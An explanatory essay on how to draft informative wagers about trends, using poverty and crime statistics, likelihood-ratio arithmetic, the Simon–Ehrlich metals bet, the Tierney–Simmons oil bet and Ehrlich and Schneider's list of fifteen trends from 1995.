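# Betting on vague trends: why "getting better" is hard to settle, and what makes a wager informative

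## What a wager on a trend has to settle in advance

In a wager, parties who disagree about an outcome agree in advance on stakes, terms and an end date. Most wagers concern single events, such as an election or a match. Others concern trends, such as whether people are becoming healthier, whether raw materials are running short, or how fast a technology will improve. The long quarrel between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich over population and resources made wagers on trends famous.

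"Things are getting better" is an underlying claim, meaning the broad belief that a bet is supposed to test, and nobody can win or lose money on it as it stands. Metaculus is a website where people post probabilities on future events. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a check that the site credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant, handed the question, could tell you definitively whether it came true. Metaculus says "Will the US decline as a world power?" struggles to pass, and suggests narrower questions, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. "Things are getting better" fails for the same reason, since the clairvoyant would have to ask which things, for whom, and since when.

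### Seven things to fix

The parties have to agree in advance on the indicator, the population, the baseline, the end date, the size of change that counts, the data source, and the rule for revised or missing data. These terms, once written down, make up the resolution criteria. Someone later applies the criteria to what happened and rules on who won, and that ruling is the resolution.

The indicator is the measured quantity that stands in for the underlying claim. A direct measure records the outcome people care about, such as life expectancy. An indirect measure records a condition that people think affects the outcome, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Even two direct measures of the same thing can disagree. Suppose two friends had bet at the end of 2022 on whether poverty in the United States would fall in 2023. The official poverty measure compares a family's cash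 income before tax with a threshold that depends on who is in the family. The Supplemental Poverty Measure also accounts for government aid, taxes, medical and work expenses, and regional housing costs. According to the 2023 edition of the Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States*, the official rate fell by 0.4 percentage points to 11.1%, while the supplemental rate rose by 0.5 points to 12.9%. The winner would depend on which measure the friends had chosen.

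Neither friend would have been cheating. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *2023 Census Poverty Data Reveal Uncertain Progress and Importance of Policy Choices* credits the fall in the official rate to a strong economy. It attributes the rise in the supplemental rate to that measure's poverty line, which follows what typical families with children spend on basic needs and had risen faster than inflation. A Census Bureau working paper, *Simplifying SPM Poverty Thresholds* (2026), also identifies the yearly updating of that line as the main reason the two measures have diverged since 2022. So the friends would have disagreed, perhaps without noticing, about whether a poverty line should rise with everyone else's standard of living.

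The choice of population can cause the same problem, because a trend can differ between groups. The Marshall Project (2023), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, reported that in the FBI's figures for 2022, gun violence against adults fell while gun violence against people under 18 rose by more than 10%.

The parties have to agree on a baseline, the starting point for the comparison. On the FBI's current figures, American violent crime in 2022 was lower than in 2020 but higher than in 2021, so the outcome of a bet that it had "come down" depends on which of those years they chose. The 2021 figure was also a poor baseline because the FBI changed its reporting system that year, and police departments as large as New York's and Los Angeles's had not yet switched over. FactCheck.org's *Crime Stats Still Show a Decline Since 2020* (2024) notes that the first estimates for 2021 used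 data from agencies covering about 65% of the population, compared with 90% or more in ordinary years.

The end date matters as much, because a few months can change the answer. The average American family's income rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025, according to WBOI's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026), but by September 2026 prices had risen faster than average wages for five months in a row. In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus asks for absolute dates, such as "September 26, 2021", rather than phrases like "in this century".

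The bettors also have to agree on how large a change counts. National statistics usually come from samples, so they vary somewhat by chance. In September 2025 the US unemployment rate had to move by 0.21 percentage points before statisticians could call the change more than sampling error at 90% confidence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. Two people who bet only that the rate "will fall" may exchange money over a drop of a tenth of a point that could be sampling error.

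A wager on a trend has to name the data source as well as the indicator. The US Justice Department publishes two national measures of violent crime. The FBI collects reports from police agencies, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics asks households what happened to them, whether or not they called the police. For 2022, the survey estimated more than 6 million violent victimisations, while the FBI recorded 1.2 million incidents. The gap between their year-on-year trends was the widest in 30 years. The criminologist Richard Rosenfeld told The Marshall Project that when two reports contrast, anyone with a stake in the matter can cherry-pick the one that suits them.

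The last thing to settle is the rule for revisions and gaps, which bettors forget most easily because a number looks final on the day it appears. In 2023 the FBI reported that violent crime had fallen from 2021 to 2022. A year later it raised its 2022 figure and lowered its 2021 figure by more, turning the fall into a rise. Settling a bet on that trend a year after autumn 2023 would have changed the winner. Smaller corrections can matter too. The Census Bureau first put the supplemental poverty rate at 12.9% for both 2023 and 2024. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) corrected coding errors, which lowered the rates for 2019 to 2023 by 0.1 to 0.3 points and raised the 2024 rate to 13.0%. The Bureau reasonably says that the trend is not meaningfully different, but a bet on whether 2023 or 2024 had the higher rate, with no minimum margin, would have gone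 from a tie to a win.

Sometimes the figure a wager depends on is never produced. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no unemployment rate for October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped the survey and nobody collected the answers afterwards. It also has no estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025, and its average for the year uses only eleven months.

A usable bet on poverty might therefore read: "The official poverty rate for all people in the United States in calendar year 2027 will be at least 0.5 percentage points below the 10.2% first published for 2025. The Census Bureau's first published figure for 2027 decides the bet. Later revisions do not count, and both sides take their stakes back if no figure has appeared by December 31, 2028." Each clause prevents one of the disputes above.

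### Stakes and the break-even probability

The break-even probability is the probability at which a bettor expects neither gain nor loss at the agreed stakes. For someone who risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, it is *a*/(*a* + *b*). For someone who risks $100 to win $100, it is 50%.

Suppose an optimist gives "yes" a 70% chance, a pessimist gives it 40%, and each stakes $100. The optimist, betting on "yes", expects to gain 0.70 × $100 − 0.30 × $100 = $40. The pessimist, betting on "no", expects to gain 0.60 × $100 − 0.40 × $100 = $20. Given their own estimates, both are sensible to want the bet. Other stakes would also work if the break-even probability for "yes" falls between 40% and 70%. For example, if the optimist risks $150 to win $100, the break-even probability is 60%, and each side still expects a profit.

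Someone who bets "yes" at even stakes might think that outcome is 51% likely or 99% likely. Anyone who wants to learn from the result therefore needs a written record of both bettors' probabilities as well as the stakes.

### How much a result can teach

An observer can use those probabilities to work out how far the result should change their opinion. Dividing the probability of the result under one view by its probability under the other gives the likelihood ratio. If the result is "yes", the ratio is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 in the optimist's favour. An observer who had thought the two views equally likely to be right should move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.75 to 1, which gives the optimist's view a probability of about 64%. If the result is "no", the ratio is 0.60/0.30 = 2 in the pessimist's favour, and the same observer should give the pessimist's view a probability of about 67%.

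These shifts are small for a bet that may take ten years to settle. Several bets would move the observer's estimate further. Five "yes" results with a ratio of 1.75 each would give a combined ratio of about 16 and raise the estimate to 94%, but only if the results were independent evidence. Five indicators of one economy tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be a good deal lower.

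Now suppose the optimist says 95% and the pessimist says 94%. A "yes" gives a ratio of 1.01, which moves the observer from 50% to 50.3% in the optimist's favor. Even a "no", the surprising answer, gives a ratio of only 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, which moves the observer to about 55% in the pessimist's favor. Perfect data and a flawless ruling would not make the bet more informative, because the two forecasts are almost the same, however much the two people disagree about the world.

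Outside shocks weaken a bet in a similar way. Suppose 70% and 40% hold for quiet times, but there is an even chance of a war, a pandemic or a financial crash that overwhelms whatever the two were arguing about and makes the chance of "yes" 50%. The optimist's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60, and the pessimist's becomes 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.45. The likelihood ratio for "yes" is now 0.60/0.45 = 1.33, enough to bring the observer's confidence in the optimist to 57%. If the observer can see that the shock did come, the ratio is exactly 1 and the result carries no information about the dispute. Anyone who bet in 2019 on American violent crime in 2020 had a similar problem, since experts count the pandemic among the causes of that year's spike. But if one side's view is that such disasters are becoming more likely, the disaster is evidence, and the bettors should not exclude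 it from the terms.

### Four tests, and the usual ways to fail them

A good wager on a trend is hard to game, so that nobody with money on the result can easily move the indicator without moving the thing it stands for. It is unambiguous, so that two honest readers with the same facts would resolve it the same way. It is binding until it is settled, so that the loser pays even if that takes decades. It is also informative, which means that either outcome would have a likelihood ratio well away from 1.

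Private bettors can't manipulate national poverty rates, but they may be able to manipulate smaller indicators. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) gives the example of using daily visits to a web forum to measure the size of its community. With enough at stake, somebody could inflate the count with bots.

According to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, one practical reason to turn down a bet that looks profitable is doubt that the other side will pay. The usual remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes until the bet is resolved. Long Bets, a public register of long-term wagers for charity, relies on a foundation to make sure each one is carried out.

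Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists several ways a forecasting question can fail the other two tests. A question is ambiguous if it uses a term with several meanings, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It is underspecified if it has no rule for a foreseeable case. For example, a question about whether software transcribes speech better than people do needs a rule for a study that finds it better in a few domains and worse in most. A resolution is spurious if it fits the question's wording but not its intention. A question about loss of life in the South China Sea, meant to capture political conflict, could resolve "yes" because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat.

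Trivial pathways are harder to spot, because the question can still resolve cleanly. Someone asks when a program will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human, hoping to learn about progress in simulating physics. The answer depends on whether anybody with money and skill enters the yearly competition. People on both sides of an argument about AI could give the same forecast for that, which moves the ratio back towards 1. Parallel Forecast also warns against badly chosen thresholds, such as asking whether yearly investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion. This is another form of the 95%-against-94% problem.

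Even a short, concrete sentence can be ambiguous. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant", since one candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave the food away. They needed an adjudicator, someone who rules when the terms call for judgement. According to Gil, the adjudicator was still not certain of the ruling afterwards.

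The four tests can conflict, and the cleanest indicator is often the least relevant. The official poverty rate is the easier of the two American measures to bet on because its definition is simpler and its threshold does not move with other families' spending. But it leaves out food assistance and tax credits, so a government could lift many families out of hardship without changing the rate. The supplemental measure is closer to what most people mean by poverty, but its threshold moves and it was recently corrected.

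Gil suggests that where precise wording would miss the point, the parties might do better to leave the wording somewhat vague and trust an adjudicator to follow the spirit of the bet. The drawback is that each side must then predict how the adjudicator will rule as well as what will happen. *Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields*, an essay on claims that no observation can settle directly, proposes betting on what share of experts will hold a view in 20 years. That works only if both bettors trust the field to move towards the truth within that time. One commenter replied that even physicists' opinions on black holes had swung sharply within five years.

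A less elegant answer is to make several bets. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting catastrophes, recommends a portfolio that combines questions that resolve rigorously but have doubtful relevance with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to resolve. The two friends arguing about poverty could bet on each measure, staking more on the one they both think is closer to what they were arguing about.

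## The 1980 bet on five metals

In his 1968 bestseller, *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich argued that population was growing faster than the supply of food and other resources, and that disaster would follow. Julian Simon thought that more people meant more minds to solve problems. Both men could turn their views about humanity's future into forecasts about prices. Ehrlich expected a growing population to use up finite raw materials, making them more expensive. Simon agreed that a shortage raises prices, but he expected the high price to end the shortage by giving people a reason to find new deposits, recycle, use less or invent a substitute.

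Both men accepted price as a measure of scarcity and disagreed about whether it would rise or fall. Ehrlich later wrote that he and his colleagues went along with the bet even though they considered renewable resources more important indicators of the state of the planet. The price of tin is also only an indirect measure of human welfare. Simon did not object to that in 1980, but he did object to indirect measures when he turned down Ehrlich's counter-offer in 1995.

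### Terms and settlement

Simon made his challenge in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*. Ehrlich had written that, if he were a gambler, he would bet at even odds that England would be gone by 2000. Simon was willing to accept that bet, but he proposed a more practical one, staking $10,000 that raw materials whose prices governments did not control, including grain and oil, would not cost more in the long run. His opponent could choose the material and any end date more than a year away. Excluding controlled prices mattered because a government can hold a price down in a shortage or prop it up in a glut, so a controlled price is poor evidence of scarcity.

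Ehrlich accepted together with John Harte and John Holdren, two colleagues at Berkeley who were supposed to be experts on natural resources. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at September 29, 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000, adjusted for inflation, on September 29, 1990, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. Because the pessimists chose the metals, nobody could say afterwards that Simon had won by picking convenient ones.

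Simon's possible loss had no limit, while Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, adjusted for inflation, because prices cannot fall below zero. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, as if Simon had borrowed Ehrlich's metals, sold them, and promised to buy them back ten years later. They argue that he should have proposed a basket of as many resources as possible, since any five can move against the general trend by luck.

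In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07 and a sheet of metal prices from Ehrlich. There was no note, according to Jennifer Weeks's (2014) review of Paul Sabin's history *The Bet*. Public Radio Tulsa reports that prices had fallen by an average of 50%, while HumanProgress's *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* (2025) gives 36% after inflation. The 36% figure fits the cheque if the parties calculated the difference in 1990 dollars.

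American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so each $200 holding had to be worth $316 in 1990 to keep its value. Chromium fell from $3.90 a pound to $3.70, which left its holding worth $190, or $126 short. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88. Tungsten lost more than half its value after inflation, and the rest of the $576 payment must have come from copper and nickel.

| Metal | Worth in 1990 of what $200 bought in 1980 | Needed to match inflation | Shortfall |
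|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | $190 | $316 | $126 |
| Tin | $89 | $316 | $227 |
| Tungsten | under $158 | $316 | over $158 |
| Copper and nickel together | over $567 | $632 | under $65 |
| Whole basket | about $1,004 | $1,580 | $576 |

Tin alone accounts for about two-fifths of the payment. Without the inflation adjustment, the bet would have been close to a tie. As the last row shows, the basket's unadjusted price ended the decade almost exactly where it began, because rises in copper and nickel offset falls in the other three metals.

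The table also shows that *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) makes a common mistake when it states that all five metals had become cheaper even before the adjustment. If they had, copper and nickel together would have been worth no more than $400, and Ehrlich would have owed at least $743.

### A clean bet with a disputed lesson

The bet was well drafted. The bettors, with $1,000 at stake, could not move the world price of nickel. Settling it took a list of prices and a calculator, and neither side disputed the result. The losers paid within weeks of the end date, ten years after making the bet.

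It is harder to say how much anyone should have learned from the bet, because metal prices respond to much besides scarcity. Kiel and colleagues list the business cycle, political upheaval in producing countries, cartels and speculation among the other influences. Anyone who treats the outcome as proof has to rule those out.

The starting date may also have mattered. Resources' *The Global Slump in Metals* describes a brief spurt in copper prices in the winter of 1979–80, months before the bet began. If the September price still included some of that rise, the baseline favoured Simon. But copper contributed too little to the payment for this to explain the result.

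Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, so his win is only limited evidence for his view. If Simon had put his chance of winning at 70% and Ehrlich had put it at 30%, the likelihood ratio would have been 2.3, which favours Simon's view but leaves plenty of room for luck.

Ehrlich said at the time that the bet "doesn't mean anything", according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991). He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but he worried more about the planet's declining capacity to absorb human impacts. Meadows concluded that the bet had changed no minds.

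That verdict may have been a little early. A friend of thirty years, writing in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* just after Ehrlich died in March 2026, recalls Ehrlich admitting that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how markets drive commodity prices down. The friend also argues that the bet missed the main issue. A stable climate, clean air and biodiversity have no market price, and the prices of the five metals could not have shown a shortage of them. This is a good objection to using the bet as a verdict on environmentalism, but it does not refute Simon's narrower point about traded materials.

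A post on Econlib (2008) argues that being asked to bet made Ehrlich's predictions more modest. He had felt free to predict mass starvation when nobody was asking him to bet, but once Simon did, he settled for predictions such as rising inequality.

### Re-running the bet in other decades

Kiel, an economist at the College of the Holy Cross, and her two co-authors asked who would have won if the same bet had started in a different year. They took yearly prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2008 from the US Geological Survey and adjusted them for inflation with the consumer price index, using a separate estimate for the years before 1913. For each starting year, they put an equal dollar amount into each metal and calculated the basket's value ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 possible ten-year bets, with an average return of 12.8%. If the bets had run for 25 years,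 he would have won 59.5% of 84. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

The 99 bets overlap, so they provide less evidence than 99 independent bets would. The bet from 1980 to 1990 and the bet from 1981 to 1991 share nine of their ten yearly price changes, so the same events mostly decide both. A lasting jump in price between 1973 and 1974 would count in all ten bets that started from 1964 to 1973. If the 99 bets were separate coin tosses, a given side would win 61 or more only about 1% of the time. But the data contain only ten complete decades that do not overlap, and in ten coin tosses a given side wins six or more 38% of the time. In an earlier count that used separate decades, which Kiel and colleagues cite, McClintick and Emmett found that Simon would have won five of the ten, as well as a bet over the whole century.

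Ehrlich's average return also depends on the last year of data. In a working paper with the same title, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) used prices only up to 2007 and found an average ten-year return of 10.5%. The published version added one more bet, from 1998 to 2008, and the average rose to 12.8%. If the other figures stayed the same, the basket's real price must have more than tripled over that decade. A rare boom of that size can give Ehrlich a healthy average return even if he wins only about half the time, so betting against him carries the same risk as short selling.

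Longer periods have not settled the matter. The asset manager Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The economist Mark Perry found a significant downward trend in an inflation-adjusted index of commodity prices from 1934 to 2013, and called Simon "more right than lucky". The two calculations are compatible, since Grantham kept the five metals and stopped during a commodity boom, while Perry used a broad index and a much longer period. The real price of copper, for example, fell over the past hundred years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, yet it trended upward from 1930 to the mid-1970s. Because a swing can last forty years, a ten-year bet is weak evidence of the direction of the long-run trend.

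### Prices in dollars and prices in hours

In *Luck or insight?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy measure the metals by the working time it takes to buy them. On that measure, the basket has become more abundant by an average of 1.75% a year since 1900, while the population grew by 1.33% a year. At that rate, the working time needed to buy the same basket falls by about 16% each decade.

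The choice between these two measures can decide the winner. Suppose that over ten years the price of the basket rises by 40%, consumer prices rise by 30%, and hourly pay rises by 50%. Adjusted for consumer prices, the basket costs 7.7% more (1.40/1.30), and Ehrlich wins. Measured in hours of work, it costs 6.7% less (1.40/1.50), and Simon wins. The two measures give different winners whenever metal prices rise faster than consumer prices but more slowly than pay.

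Adjusting for consumer prices shows whether metals have become more expensive relative to other goods, which is close to what people mean by scarcity. Pricing metals in hours of work shows whether people can afford more of them, which is closer to welfare and to Simon's broader optimism. But if pay rises because of better medicine or faster computers, metals will look more abundant by this second measure even if nothing has changed in the mines. The consumer price index is the fairer choice for judging the 1980 bet because the parties had agreed to adjust for inflation.

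### The oil bet of 2005

In August 2005 Matthew Simmons, who ran an investment bank specialising in energy, predicted in *The New York Times Magazine* that oil prices would soar. He believed in "peak oil", the idea that world production was about to decline. John Tierney, a columnist and a friend of the late Julian Simon, proposed a bet. Tierney gives the terms in *Economic Optimism?*, a 2010 column in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. Oil then cost about $65 a barrel, and Simmons staked $5,000 that it would average at least $200 in 2010, measured in 2005 dollars. Simon's widow, Rita Simon, took half of Tierney's side of the bet.

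Oil reached $145 in the summer of 2008, then fell below $50 when the recession hit. The average for 2010 was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died in August 2010, but the colleagues handling his affairs checked the numbers and awarded the $5,000 to Tierney and Rita Simon. Using a yearly average was sensible because it stopped a brief spike from deciding the result.

The losing side again had an explanation. Steven Kopits, an energy consultant, argued in Resilience's *The Tierney-Simmons bet* (2011) that Simmons would have been right if he had said only that oil would become more expensive. Kopits added that the price had come back down because a severe recession cut American oil use, and he did not think unemployment should count as abundance. Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses* quotes David Murphy, who objected that the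 1980 and 2005 bets both assumed that only depletion would affect prices. Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010) separately argues that even a low chance of having reached peak oil could justify policy precautions if the consequences were bad enough.

Another wager shows how much the threshold mattered. In October 2000, when oil cost about $30 a barrel, the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet David South, a forestry professor, that the inflation-adjusted price would fall to $25 by 2010. Madjd-Sadjadi paid in January 2010, when oil was at $81. The side that was optimistic about supply lost this bet and won the other in the same year, at nearly the same oil price.

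Simmons also accepted surprisingly poor terms. Econlib (2005) describes the bet as apparently at even odds, so his break-even probability was 50%. In Econbrowser's *The PR of PO*, the economist James Hamilton pointed out that Simmons could instead have paid $5,800 for an option to buy oil at $70 in December 2010. The option would have paid $130,000 with oil at $200, so its break-even probability was under 5% even if it paid nothing at any lower price. Hamilton concluded that Simmons was paying for publicity. Some of his readers replied that Simmons also had his reputation and business at stake. That is fair, but it also means that nobody can infer his real probability from the $5,000.

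### A bold threshold against "up or down"

If oil had reached $200, a forecast of that price would have been more informative than a forecast that oil would go up. Suppose a believer in peak oil gave a 50% chance of $200 or more in 2010 and a 90% chance of any price above $65, while a follower of Simon gave 2% and 40%. These numbers are invented but consistent with the two positions.

If oil had reached $200, the result would have favoured the believer by 25 to 1. Failing to reach it favours Simon's follower by only 0.98/0.50, or about 2 to 1, because the believer had given a miss a 50% chance. On a simple bet about whether oil would rise above $65, the actual price of $71 favours the believer by 0.90/0.40, or 2.25 to 1, so the same price favours opposite sides in the two bets.

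An observer who knows only that the price ended between $65 and $200 learns almost nothing about which view was better, because the believer gave that range a 40% chance and Simon's follower gave it 38%. A third forecast, for a price within that range, would have helped. If the believer had put the chance of passing $100 at 80%, and Simon's follower had put it at 12%, then the believer would have given a price between $65 and $100 a 10% chance and Simon's follower would have given it 28%. A price in that range would then favour Simon's follower by 2.8 to 1. The 1980 bet needed no extra thresholds to keep this detail, because the payment grew with the change in price. Anyone who knew the terms could work out from the cheque how far the metals had fallen.

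## The fifteen trends of 1995 and Simon's Olympic reply

In 1980 Simon offered to bet only on the prices of raw materials. By 1995 he was offering to bet on almost anything that affects how people live, and Ehrlich answered with a list of fifteen trends. Simon refused all of them, and the two men never made a second bet because they could not agree on what to measure.

### Challenge, offer and refusal

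Simon used the 25th anniversary of Earth Day, in April 1995, to renew his challenge. In *Earth Day*, Simon (1995) conceded that a single bet proves little and said he had therefore broadened his offer. He would stake up to a month's earnings on the improvement of "just about any trend pertaining to material human welfare". His opponent could choose the trend, the part of the world and the year of comparison. Simon's examples were life expectancy, the price of a natural resource, the number of telephones per person and "some measure of air or water pollution". He also claimed that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved in the United States and in the world as a whole, with only temporary and local exceptions.

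Simon repeated the challenge in the San Francisco Chronicle on May 12. Ehrlich and his Stanford colleague, the climatologist Stephen Schneider, replied in the same newspaper three days later, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. They offered to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends they expected to worsen over ten years. The total, $15,000, was a month's pay only for someone earning $180,000 a year.

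Simon turned Ehrlich and Schneider down within days. Schneider reported in the American Physical Society's newsletter in 1996 that Simon, in the Chronicle of May 18, said he did not offer to bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". The example was odd because the ozone layer was not on their list. They had proposed a bet on ozone in the lower atmosphere, which is part of smog and harms lungs and crops. The ozone layer is much higher up and shields people from ultraviolet light.

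Schneider was not a neutral witness, since he was writing to complain that Simon had attributed a false quotation to him in the same newsletter. But Simon's own words show that he had not narrowed his challenge. Ten months after the refusal, he was still offering in *Resources and Population* to bet that "any trend in material human welfare" would improve, with the opponent picking the trend, the country and the year.

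In a passage that Econlib quotes, Ehrlich and his wife later explained that they had hoped the offer would lead Simon to withdraw his claim that all trends were positive, or to pay $10,000 to $15,000 to environmental charities in 2005. Failing that, they wanted the public to see that he would not back up his rhetoric, and they wrote that this was what happened. They also called bets a poor way to settle disputes about the human future. Given these aims, Ehrlich and Schneider had no reason to look for trends on which Simon stood a fair chance.

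### The list

*The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, by the economist Bryan Caplan at Bet On It, reprints all fifteen trends. Caplan has long argued that people should bet on their public claims. In the table below, a measure counts as direct if it records how people are faring, because Simon's challenge was about human welfare. Someone who values forests and wildlife for their own sake would also count nos. 10 and 12 as direct.

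| No. | Forecast for 2004 compared with 1994 | Direct or indirect | Easy or hard to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher temperatures (three-year averages) | Indirect | Easy |
| 2 | More carbon dioxide in the atmosphere | Indirect | Easy |
| 3 | More nitrous oxide in the atmosphere | Indirect | Easy |
| 4 | More ozone in the lower atmosphere | Indirect | Hard: varies by place and season |
| 5 | "Significantly" greater sulphur dioxide emissions in Asia | Indirect | Hard: no threshold for "significantly" |
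| 6 | Less fertile cropland per person | Indirect | Hard: no standard meaning of "fertile" |
| 7 | Less agricultural soil per person | Indirect | Hard: could mean area, depth or weight |
| 8 | Less rice and wheat grown per person (three-year averages) | Indirect | Easy |
| 9 | Less firewood available per person in developing nations | Indirect | Hard: many people gather their own |
| 10 | "Significantly" less virgin tropical moist forest | Indirect | Hard: "virgin" depends on a forest's history |
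| 11 | Smaller ocean fish catch per person | Indirect | Easy |
| 12 | Fewer plant and animal species | Indirect | Hard: nobody has a full count |
| 13 | More deaths from AIDS | Direct | Easy, from published estimates |
| 14 | Lower sperm counts and more reproductive disorders | Partly direct | Hard: two claims in one |
| 15 | Wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest 10% | Disputed | Hard: "gap" could mean a difference or a ratio |

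Ehrlich and Schneider gave a reason for including most of the trends, usually one that connected the trend to human welfare. They noted, for example, that sulphur dioxide causes acid rain and damages health, and that more than a billion people depended on wood for energy. These reasons show why someone might care about an indirect measure of welfare, but the measure is still indirect. AIDS deaths are the only trend on the list that is both plainly direct and easy to measure.

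Using three-year averages for temperature and harvests was sensible, because it kept one hot summer or one drought from deciding the bet. But the wording gives no data source for any of the fifteen trends, and some terms could have produced opposite rulings. Suppose the average wealth of the poorest tenth doubles from $100 to $200, while that of the richest tenth rises from $100,000 to $150,000. Ehrlich and Schneider would win no. 15 on the difference between the two, which grows from $99,900 to $149,800, but Simon would win on the ratio, which falls from 1,000 to 750.

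### Simon's objection

Simon gave his best-known answer later, in an interview that the magazine *Skeptic* published in 1997 (Collins, 2011, *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*). He predicted that the average performance at the next Olympics would be better than at the last one, since performances had generally improved from one Games to the next. He said that Ehrlich and others wanted to bet on "the conditions of the track, or the weather, or the officials" rather than on the athletes. In this analogy, life expectancy and food intake correspond to the performances, and carbon dioxide and cropland to the track. "Average performance" is itself hard to measure, but that does not affect Simon's objection.

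The fullest study of the offer is *Care to Wager Again*, a two-part paper by Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021). They find two reasons for the refusal besides the preference for direct measures. One was government policy. In 1980 Simon had excluded materials whose prices governments controlled. He believed that creative people in free markets solve environmental problems, and that governments often cause them by meddling with markets or failing to secure property rights. On that view, a trend that worsens under bad policy is weak evidence of what free people can do. Caplan applies similar reasoning to ocean fishing in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. Nobody owns the open sea, so he would expect rising demand to deplete the fish there, and fish farming to more than make up for the loss.

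Simon's remaining reason was that environmental damage often rises with income at first and falls later, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. A poor country that builds factories gets dirtier air along with higher wages. As its people grow richer, they become less willing to tolerate the pollution and more able to pay to clean it up. Suppose a country's pollution index is 100 in 1994, 140 in 2004 and 80 in 2024. The pessimist wins a bet that ends in 2004, but the optimist wins if the bet runs to 2024, even though both predicted the same curve.

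Simon never made a formal counter-offer with stakes and dates, but he named indicators he would accept, including mortality and illness, life expectancy, calorie intake, food prices, food output and fish consumption, including farmed fish. He suggested deaths from skin cancer in place of the ozone layer. The historian Paul Sabin, writing in the Bangor Daily News, adds leisure time, purchasing power and commodity prices. Commodity prices do not fit Simon's own rule, because cheap copper helps people only through what they do with it.

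### Who would have won

Desrochers and his co-authors worked out how the fifteen bets would have ended. According to the figures Bet On It quotes from their paper, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven for 1994 to 2004, Simon would have won one, and three are too uncertain to call. If Simon had taken all fifteen and the parties had cancelled the three uncertain ones, he would have paid a net $10,000.

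The researchers often needed proxies to reach these verdicts, using measured quantities in place of unmeasured ones. They labelled an indicator "problematic" when Ehrlich and Schneider's wording did not match anything clearly defined or measured in the scientific literature. One such indicator was "fertile cropland". No statistic of that name exists in the technical literature, so the researchers inferred the winner. They reasoned that the population had grown so much that cropland per person must have fallen, even if farmers had added cropland by draining wetlands and ploughing up pastures. The inference is reasonable, but a bettor with money at stake could have contested it, because the terms did not provide for settling the bet by inference.

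Other entries needed substitutes for similar reasons. Satellite images of tree cover alone don't show whether anyone has ever logged a forest. Estimates of how much firewood people burn omit the wood they leave in the forest, which also counts as "available." Biologists are still discovering species, so the number of known species can rise while the true number falls.

The second part of the study extends the comparison to the latest data then available. On that data, Ehrlich and Schneider win nine trends, Simon wins three, and three remain uncertain. A later end date can change the result. For example, Ehrlich and Schneider correctly predicted a large rise in AIDS deaths, but the number later fell steeply.

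Simon would have done far better on the indicators he preferred. A baby born in 1994 could expect to live 66.1 years, compared with 68.7 years for one born in 2004 and 72.6 years for one born in 2018. Calories available per person increased. Fish consumption per person, including farmed fish, rose by 7% from 1994 to 2004 and by another 17% by 2015, or about 25% in all. Simon would have lost only on skin cancer, because the age-adjusted rate had risen slightly since 1995. But skin cancer is a poor test of the ozone layer over a decade, because the disease can take many years to develop and diagnoses can rise when doctors look for it more carefully.

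Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated Simon's optimism. Their figures support the claim that people's lives improved, but the conclusion holds for the 1995 offer only if its terms are changed. Ehrlich and Schneider proposed to settle in 2004, and by then they were ahead by eleven to one. AIDS deaths fell after 2004, but Simon would still have lost $1,000 on that trend.

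### Trends that would worsen even if Simon was right

The analogy is most convincing for trends that progress itself makes worse. Suppose the population grows by 14% over ten years while cropland area stays the same. Cropland per person then falls by about 12%. If farmers also raise their yield per hectare by 25%, Ehrlich and Schneider win no. 6 even though the harvest per person rises by nearly 10%.

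In *Resources and Population*, Simon argued that farming might need less land even as the population grew, and described a one-acre indoor farm that could feed a thousand people. His own theory therefore led him to expect a fall in cropland per person. Caplan raises related objections to other items. Rich people burn almost no firewood, so a decline in its supply could accompany a move to better fuels. He asks why no. 8 covers rice and wheat instead of calories, and why no. 15 concerns inequality instead of the income of the poorest tenth.

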